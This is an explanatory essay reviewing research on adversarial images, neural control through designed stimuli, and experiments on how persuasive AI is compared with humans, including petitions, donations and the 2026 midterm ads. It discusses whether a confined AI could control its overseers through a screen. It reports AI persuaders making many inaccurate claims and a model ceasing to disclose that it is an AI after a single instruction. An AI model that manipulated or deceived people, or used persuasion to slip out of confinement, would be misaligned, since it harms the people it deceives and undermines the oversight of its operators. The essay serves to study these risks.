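Some milder involuntary responses are closer to actions. People duck when something looms at them, and reading about yawning makes some readers yawn. But these are short, fixed responses that people already have, and nobody can combine them to make someone carry out a bank transfer.

### How to make an image that a machine misreads

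The main reason to take subtler exploits seriously is that artificial vision systems are vulnerable to them. An image classifier is a program that takes in the numbers describing an image's pixels and gives a probability for each of its categories, such as 95% for "bear" and 0.1% for "truck". *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fool a classifier.

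The attacker starts with a photograph of a bear and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "truck". This is quick for anyone who has the classifier's internal settings. The attacker then nudges every pixel in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats. To keep the picture looking like a bear, no pixel may move by more than a small amount, ε, on a scale from 0 to 255. In symbols, the attacker looks for the altered image X′ that solves:

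maximise P(truck | X′), subject to |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Each small change to a pixel value has almost no effect by itself. But a typical classifier's input contains 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and the attacker chooses the changes so that their effects add up. The classifier labels the resulting adversarial image a truck with high confidence, while a person sees a bear with some faint speckle.

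Nobody can do this calculation for a human brain, because nobody has its settings. But adversarial images made to fool one classifier often fool others that the attacker has never accessed, so researchers wondered whether some would fool people too.

### What adversarial images do to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled ten image classifiers at once. Some of the classifiers had been modified to blur pictures as the human eye does. The researchers showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, then asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Sometimes neither label was correct. When the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, and had been altered to make classifiers label it "dog", people chose "dog" more than half the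 time.

When one of the answers was right, people made more mistakes with the speckle upright than upside down. Turning it upside down spoils its fit with the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Elsayed's, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently for the same 38 people. People with unlimited viewing time generally saw the images correctly.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Their choices matched the classifiers' output about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect is real, but it appeared only because people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. The hidden brand name in the iced-tea experiment had a similarly limited effect.

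Other researchers doubted that people and machines respond to adversarial images in much the same way. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* had reported that people could often guess how a machine would label these images. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as which answers people could choose from. Some people had apparently been guessing from superficial features such as colour.

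Researchers got much larger effects with "robust" classifiers, which are trained on adversarial images so that small changes fool them less easily. Fooling these classifiers requires changing features that people also tend to notice. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust classifiers to alter photographs of animals, showed each result for a fifth of a second, and asked people which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. With the largest changes in the main tests, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

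The total change in those pictures was equivalent to shifting every pixel value by about 8% of its range, which is surprisingly little for such a large effect. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary classifier had hardly any effect on people. But the larger effect came from giving a dog photograph a cat's face and fur, which an illustrator could also do by hand. The result is partly a picture of a cat, so someone who calls it a cat is seeing it fairly accurately.

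None of these experiments changed what people wanted, only what they reported seeing. Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look less trustworthy, but they did not test this. A cruder alteration did affect preferences in experiments that Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues published in 2008. They blended candidates' faces with voters' own faces. The voters didn't notice, but they tended to prefer the candidate made to look like them. When the candidates were George W. Bush and John Kerry, a week before the 2004 election, this worked on independents and weak partisans but not on strong partisans.

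### Pictures and sentences that drive chosen neurons

Other researchers have used images to try to control neurons directly, rather than studying what people see. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used electrodes to record neurons in V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway. They modelled how the neurons at each site respond to images, then had a computer design images that the model predicted would excite them. According to the news article *Such tailored regulation of neural activity*, the designed images excited the neurons more than any natural image did at 40 of 59 sites, and generally drove the neurons 39% above their highest response to a natural image. When the researchers tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, the designed images did significantly better than natural ones at 25 of 33 sites.

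Bashivan's images were abstract patterns, which a viewer would notice at once. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports strong effects from nearly invisible changes to ordinary photographs. The effects were in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. One site there normally produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes a second, depending on the picture, but averaged 514 with altered pictures.

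The researchers implanted two or three arrays of 96 electrodes in each of three monkeys. They began each experiment by showing a monkey more than 10,000 pictures, twice each, to build a model of about ten sites in an area with around ten million neurons. They had to calculate a new alteration for every picture, because their model predicted that no fixed pattern would work on all of them. They did not test whether the alterations changed the monkeys' behaviour. The alterations were almost invisible but strongly affected the neurons, so it may be possible to push some neurons far outside their usual range without changing much of what the animal sees.

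Similar methods work on people, but less precisely. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that computed images reliably raised activity in chosen regions of the human visual system, as measured by a brain scanner.

Sentences can also be chosen to raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to predict how strongly these areas would respond to any sentence, then searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. In three new people, the sentences chosen to excite these areas raised the response by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences,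 and those chosen to quieten them lowered it by 97.5%. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type, the increase was 12.9% and the decrease was 56.6%.

One of the chosen sentences that most increased activity in the brain's language areas was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one that most reduced it was "We were sitting on the couch". These areas seem to become more active mainly when a sentence is surprising or badly formed. A large change in brain activity can therefore mean only that the reader is puzzled.

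### Do pictures persuade better than words?

Pictures could also persuade in a more ordinary way, by being more convincing or moving than text. The best comparison comes from a 2021 study by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, who tested 72 political video clips on about 7,600 Americans. For each message, people watched the video, read a detailed transcript of it, or got neither. Those who watched the video were more likely than those who read the transcript to believe the events had really happened. But video was only slightly better than text at changing people's political attitudes or what they said they would do.

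Fake video doesn't seem to deceive people more than text or audio does. Soubhik Barari and colleagues showed people computer-generated videos of a politician in scandals that never took place. Nearly half were deceived, about as many as when the same stories came as text or audio. Those videos are several years old, and today's are more realistic. Better fakes will remove some of the clues that give a video away, but they can't make a story much more convincing to people who already believe it when they read it.

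A picture can make a claim seem truer even when it provides no evidence for it. In 2012 Eryn Newman and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to accept trivia claims shown with such pictures, for example a claim about thermometers beside a photograph of a thermometer. In advertising, a good AI-generated image can outperform a professional photograph. Jochen Hartmann and colleagues reported that one AI-generated banner drew up to 50% more clicks than a human-made image.

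A single photograph occasionally moves many people to act. In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed a picture of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned and washed up on a Turkish beach. Paul Slovic and colleagues found that a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees received more than a hundred times as many donations a day in the following week as in the week before. Written reports of several hundred thousand deaths had not had this effect. There was no control group, and the accompanying news coverage must have helped. Most of the increase had gone within about six weeks. The photograph gave people a good reason to donate, so it moved them without bypassing their judgement.

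### The argument for direct control

Few scientists would dispute that some brain state comes just before anything a person does. If their brain were in that state, they would act, whatever they had wanted a minute earlier. What people see and read changes the state of their brain, so the case for direct control is that some sequence of pictures or words might lead from the present state to the required one. Adversarial images make this easier to believe, because they show that a network that handles ordinary inputs sensibly can respond absurdly to inputs that look almost the same.

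The weak step in the argument is assuming that, because the state exists, there is a way to reach it. A house's front door can be open, but no temperature will make the thermostat open it, because the thermostat isn't connected to the lock. A person's eyes are much better connected, and what someone sees can lead to almost any movement. But apart from reflexes, this usually depends on how the person interprets what they see, as when someone reads "Fire!", believes it, and runs.

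*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers used electrodes to stimulate high-level visual areas in two monkeys' brains, changing what the monkeys chose in a recognition task. This shows that altering activity in a chosen part of the brain can change a decision about what is on a screen. The method required surgery, and the monkeys were already choosing between a set of given answers.

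Even if some image or text could make a person perform a particular act, an AI would still have to find it. An AI that could only communicate through a screen would face several obstacles, and greater intelligence would help with some much more than others.

### Obstacles that intelligence could reduce

The AI would not have the brain's settings, so it would have to work from a model of people in general. Such models can be useful. Tuckute and colleagues, for example, used data from five people to predict the responses of three others. A more intelligent system could build much better models. But a search for inputs with extreme effects tends to find inputs the model is wrong about, because an overestimated effect can look the same as a real one. In the 2025 monkey experiments, the model consistently predicted larger effects than the electrodes recorded.

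Even good models of vision still differ from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two robust classifiers gave opposite answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers used in the search agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each disagreeing pair matched the person's choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

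Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to exploit differences in how people perceive images. They had 18 people identify about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits each, adjusted a model to fit each person, and designed new digits that one member of a pair should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. The pair split between the two intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set of images. When they did split, it was in the intended direction about 12 points more often. So 500 answers per person modestly improved predictions of how someone would read an ambiguous digit. An AI that talked to someone every day for a year would have far more data and could probably learn a great deal about them, though mostly about their opinions and habits rather than how their neurons respond.

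An AI would also have few chances to practise on a person. Reznik and colleagues' search could test up to 11,000 candidate images in a single run, and the classifiers gave exact probabilities each time, so even slight progress was measurable. A person who says no to a thousand messages reveals much less about which ones came close, and is likely to get suspicious long before the last one.

An attacker can do some of its practice on a simulation instead of on real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, considered it unfeasible to train an AI against live people, so they trained it against a model built from 484 people's choices in a simple game. Players repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiley face if they had won. Before each pick, the AI decided which squares would win, but it had to give both squares the same number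 of wins overall. To steer players towards one square, it learned to place that square's wins where players would find them and to use up the other's when players were unlikely to pick it. When 157 new people played, they picked the AI's chosen square 70% of the time.

In this experiment, the AI changed people's actions without first practising on them, but nothing important depended on which square they picked. The AI manipulated them by controlling what they saw. They still used their judgement, and reasonably preferred the square that seemed to win more often.

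### Obstacles that intelligence could not remove

Text carries very little information into the brain. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so someone reading 240 words a minute takes in about 24 bits a second. Sixteen hours of non-stop reading would deliver about 1.4 million bits, or one bit for about every 60,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. No one, however clever, could specify an arbitrary brain state with so little information. Pictures carry much more, but operators can restrict a confined AI to sending plain text, which also rules out flashing lights and altered photographs.

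Text and images carry too little information to write a new program into someone's brain, but a short message can still have a large effect if it triggers a response the brain already has, as a six-letter password can unlock an entire computer. There is very little evidence that hidden responses of this kind exist, beyond seizures and reflexes.

The brain's activity is also hard to predict in detail. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. Those spikes affect other neurons in turn, so tiny disturbances quickly change the exact pattern of firing. To predict that pattern even a second ahead, an AI, however intelligent, would need to measure the brain far more finely than it could through a keyboard or a camera.

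Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular street three weeks from now, but they can confidently say that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a person's individual neurons fire unpredictably, but what they believe, whom they trust and what they fear stay stable. An AI could learn these things from conversation and use words to act on them, as human persuaders have always done. A very intelligent AI that wanted to control someone through a screen would therefore probably do better to talk to them than to look for a picture that bypasses their judgement.

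## How persuasive are current AI systems in experiments?

If talking to people is the best way for an AI to influence them, researchers can measure how well it works, because existing AI systems converse fluently and many people will take part for a small fee. In early trials, AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people. In the best recent trial, it was more persuasive than every group of humans the researchers recruited, including one with four world-champion debaters. But its lead was only a few points on a 100-point scale, and the people it persuaded had little to lose.

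### A contest with champions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding of these trials. Most of them work at Oxford or at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets.

In the first three experiments, each target first rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100. Software then connected them by text to an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics. Nobody told the targets whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards the targets rated the proposal again.

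The researchers recruited four groups of human opponents, three of them chosen for skill. The first group was 132 ordinary survey workers. For the second, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 other people and invited about the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000.

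| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. The television advertisements Coppock tested moved opinions of candidates by the equivalent of about one point, although people probably change their minds more easily about a policy than about a presidential candidate. Among targets who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Some of these people would have switched anyway, because answers to such questions vary from moment to moment.

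Forty-three of the debaters came back for the coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the target, and what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of coaching they did 1.0 point better, which could be chance.

An average can hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately. None had a larger estimated effect than the AI. But these estimates are rough because most of the persuaders held fewer than thirty conversations, and no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part. The trial shows that AI beats very good human persuaders at this task, but not whether it beats the best.

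### Speed, length and the number of claims

A human debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the humans also could not paste in text they had prepared in advance.

The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to wait as long as a debater would and write replies of about the same length. This version tied almost exactly with the coached debaters, so the unrestricted AI's lead came from the speed and length of its replies, not from better wording.

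The AI filled most of its extra space with factual claims. The unrestricted AI averaged about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a typical conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the researchers found that the number of these claims per conversation, called claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. Targets also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well they felt understood.

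Claim density is probably not the whole explanation. Slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The debaters' results are also hard to explain by claim density alone. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive than each of the AI's.

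The researchers also don't know why making more claims helps. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the target. People may also hardly weigh the claims and instead take their number as a sign of a strong case.

### Whether it matters if the claims are true

Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally. Participants could not tell them apart, and those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. People also felt just as well informed after hearing false claims as after hearing true ones.

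In an earlier and larger trial, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling a model to use fabricated information led it to make slightly more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. The methods that did make models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model which has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones.

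These conversations fall somewhere between honest persuasion and manipulation. The AI gave reasons that people could in principle check, and most of its claims in the earlier trial were true, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. An AI that knowingly included false claims would be manipulating people, and the conversation would feel the same to them.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

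The earlier trial, published in *Science* in 2025, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Its main purpose was to find out which changes to an AI make it more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
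| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (leading companies' models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the target | 0.4 |

The second model in the table was a reward model, which the researchers trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of the leading models. Training models only to imitate the most persuasive of the earlier conversations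 made no clear difference.

Deep canvassing, in which people exchange personal stories, has worked when done door to door in the United States. But telling a model to use it made the model less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Part of the reason may be that an AI has no life to tell stories about. People may also enjoy being listened to by someone at their door more than by an AI on a screen.

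The small gain from personal information is surprising given the concern about Cambridge Analytica, and it conflicts with a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or with one another. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the humans only when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, sex and politics. The *Science* trial deserves more weight because it was far larger and tested several methods of tailoring, none of which added more than one point. But its models had only the answers to a short questionnaire, and nobody has run a comparable trial with an AI that has talked to the target every day for a year.

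Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most effective features would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

People who expect a low ceiling on persuasion can point to the small effect of model size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in training computation would add only about three points. The AI systems in the 2026 trial also moved people only slightly more than the best model in the 2025 trial, which moved them 11.8 points, though the two trials used different issues and instructions.

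Those who expect AI to become more persuasive can argue that increasing model size was never the main way to get there. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in how OpenAI had trained them after the first stage, and seven months of changes to that training increased persuasion more than the hundredfold increase in size would. The response scale also limits the measured effect, since someone who starts at 70 can move up by only 30 points. A 15-minute conversation about policy may never have a much larger effect, whoever is talking. Even then, we would not know what a better persuader could do in a month, or with a different kind of request.

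### Why other studies found no lead

Tadepalli summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. It found no real difference on average, but the results varied widely. Most of the variation was associated with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. With only seven studies, three factors could appear to explain a lot by chance, but other trials suggest that all three matter.

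The models in the early studies were weaker. In 2021 an IBM debating system could not match professional debaters. The format also matters because an AI's speed gives it an advantage in a live chat, where a human has to compose every reply while the target waits, but not when a person can take an hour to write a single message.

How persuasive an AI is also depends on the topic. In trials published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had AI systems talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. Americans had strong opinions about Trump and had heard about him for years, so an AI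 could probably add little. Tadepalli notes that the effects were still several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. When the researchers stopped the AI from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion with a quiz that offered people a bonus for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader chatted with them and pushed either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person who would be paid for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude pushed about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. When that answer was wrong, the figures were about 46% and 35%.

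Claude could therefore help or harm people roughly equally easily. People it steered towards right answers scored about 12 points higher than people who took the quiz alone, while those it steered towards wrong answers scored about 15 points lower and earned less. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek V3, was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for right answers but not for wrong ones. People who don't know the answer to a trivia question have little reason to resist a confident partner. The quiz therefore shows how easily an AI can mislead people about facts they have no stake in, but it is weaker evidence about firmly held beliefs.

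### From opinions to actions

All of these trials measured opinions or answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and gave each one a cause, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, protecting trees or improving the treatment of pigs. They instructed the AI to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim. They counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a petition website and pressed the button.

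The AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, gives the underlying shares, drawing on AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). About 21% signed without the persuasive conversation and about 40% with it. The persuasion rate is therefore:

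(0.40 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.24, or 24%

Out of every hundred people, 79 would not have signed otherwise, and the AI persuaded 19 of them, or 24%. That is close to the 26% for canvassers who got people in New Haven to vote, and far below the 62% for Milgram's experimenter.

The comparison with getting people to vote is apt, because the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. They had a reason to sign but hadn't got round to it, or had never seen the petition. The AI raised average support for the petitions by only 0.15 of a standard deviation. Much ordinary campaigning consists of getting supporters to act, so this ability is useful to a political party, but it doesn't show that an AI can get people to do what they think is wrong.

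The petition experiments also cast doubt on how much can be learned from trials that measure only opinions. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, let the AI choose among all the others. Leading people through a series of growing commitments, as swindlers do, gained 20.6 points, only slightly better than average. Across the different versions of the AI, success at changing opinions had no clear relation to success at getting signatures. This was a weak test, though, because every version was fairly good at getting signatures, so there was little variation to explain.

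People were less willing to help when the request took effort. In the first petition experiment, participants could click on the screen up to a hundred times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance once one popular cause, child poverty, was excluded.

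The results were clearer when researchers measured donations. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave targets a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 points, or about 21 pence.

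Claude did this mainly by getting donors to give more, and partly by getting slightly more people to give. Having to type probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since most of their experience would have been in speech. But they knew the charity and the job, and Claude still had three times their effect.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the targets of the contest again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The people from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave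 away.

Shorter follow-ups have found more of the effect remaining. In the *Science* trial, between 36% and 42% was left after a month. In 2024 Thomas Costello and two colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and showed no sign of recovering two months later. This effect may have lasted better because people learned why particular pieces of evidence were worthless, which may stay with them longer than a slightly warmer feeling towards a policy. Costello and others have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

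The small effect that remained after ten months is evidence that the original effect was real. If participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, those who had talked to the AI should no longer have differed from the control group by then.

How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's aim. A campaign that talks to voters in spring will lose most of its gains by autumn unless it talks to them again. But if a persuader only needs someone to sign, pay or press a button during the conversation, it doesn't matter to the persuader if that person changes their mind a month later.

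### Labels, warnings and repeated contact

The targets in the contest did not know whether they were talking to an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling people would make AI messages less persuasive, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

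Support rose by an average of 9.7 points, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, with an uncertainty of about two points either way, so a label might still reduce persuasion a little. Older people responded less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human. The author's identity may have seemed unimportant because the messages were short and factual, and the researchers had chosen topics on which few people had firm opinions.

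Earlier studies disagreed about whether people are less persuaded by arguments they think an AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found such arguments much less convincing, especially compared with arguments they thought a human expert wrote. In another, people rated the supposed AI author as less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice. The effect may be shrinking as people get used to AI. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

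Someone also has to attach the label. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time in one test, but less than 5% of the time after a single instruction never to do so.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about an AI writing assistant's bias did not reduce its influence on their opinions, even though a warning gives people a reason to distrust what the AI says. The assistant suggested how to finish people's sentences as they wrote about social issues. Its suggestions all leaned one way, and the writers' own opinions moved in the same direction, whether they were told about the bias beforehand or afterwards. Most of those who got no warning never noticed the bias. However, the suggestions were mild nudges, and the warnings did not give anyone a strong motive to resist. An employee who has heard that an AI may try to get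 them to break a rule has a much clearer idea of what to refuse.

There is some evidence that people become harder for an AI to persuade with practice. In the quiz experiments, the AI's advantage shrank as people went through the questions, while human persuaders stayed about as effective. Quiz takers may have noticed that the AI was sometimes wrong despite its fluency, or grown tired of its long messages. But an hour of trivia with an unfamiliar AI is very different from months with one that is usually helpful, which would give people good reason to trust it more. Researchers have not yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations about the same subject add up or wear off.

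### What nobody has asked people to do

No one in these trials was asked to break a duty or do something they knew was against their interests. The charity experiment could cost each participant at most £1. Signing a petition takes a minute and has no consequences beyond a few emails. The quiz came closest to harming people, since those who believed a wrong answer lost part of a bonus, but they thought they were acting in their own interest.

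Higher stakes could make people harder or easier to persuade. People may give away a pound, or change their rating of a policy they had barely thought about, because arguing isn't worth the effort. If their savings or job were at risk, they would think harder and ask other people. But most of Milgram's volunteers did something they found horrible when an experimenter told them to. Responses to small requests are therefore not a reliable guide to how people would respond to large ones, which ethics committees will rarely let researchers test.

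The trials also used paid participants who had agreed to have a conversation. They had no prior relationship with the AI and usually talked with it for about 15 minutes. The AI could not befriend them over weeks, cut them off from other advice, or return with a new approach after they said no. Participants had not committed beforehand to resisting persuasion and had no reason to.

The middle reading is that enough skill and time would win over any given person. The experiments leave this open because no trial has gone back to the people who resisted and kept trying to persuade them. The average shift of 13 points doesn't show how many people did not move at all. About half of those who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking to the AI, and three in four of those who would not have signed a petition still didn't sign. A longer conversation or a better AI might have persuaded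 many of them.

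## Does AI persuasion work as well outside experiments?

Participants in these trials were paid to read what the persuader wrote. In ordinary life, people can delete a message unread, and most do. Campaigns, propagandists and scammers have all used AI on people outside studies, with results ranging from almost no effect to the theft of $25 million from one company. These results are harder to interpret than those of a trial because there is rarely a control group.

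### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI on a large scale. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times what campaigns had spent on such ads in the previous election cycle, and that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Most of the money was spent late in the campaign. By early September, the academics who track political advertising at Wesleyan Media Project had counted at least 164 AI ads, with spending of at least $80 million (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). AI ads made up less than 3% of ad spending, as campaigns had spent over $7 billion on advertising of all kinds by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in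 Senate Races* (2026).

The Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents faked most often, won his Senate race in Texas. He used the fakes against his opponent, with one ad that carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Republican strategists told NPR afterwards that they were still learning and had much left to try (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Tadepalli adds that the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI ads had produced a late swing toward the Republicans, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

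This makes a very large effect unlikely, but doesn't rule out one of ordinary size. Television ads usually move votes by less than a point, which would be too small to detect with a four-point polling error. Viewers also can't argue with an AI-generated ad or ask it questions, so the ads don't benefit from the speed and stock of facts that help AI in conversation. The polling site FiftyPlusOne, in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, speculates that the ads are designed to spread among online supporters, who then donate, so some may not have been meant for undecided voters.

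The ads could also do harm without winning any votes. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worry that voters will start to doubt real footage too.

### Text messages that few people answer

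A few campaigns tried using AI for conversation, which is what it does best. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who had chatbots text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give such a chatbot approved material, and it can hold thousands of conversations a day. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry expected a revolution, while others thought political texts were annoying and AI would not improve them.

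Tadepalli cites one campaign that told CBS that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the campaign texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long. If the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of that last group, which would be a very good result in a general election, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes.

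AI persuasion might still be worth paying for. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods (cited in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). On those figures, AI would make campaigning somewhat cheaper but would not transform it.

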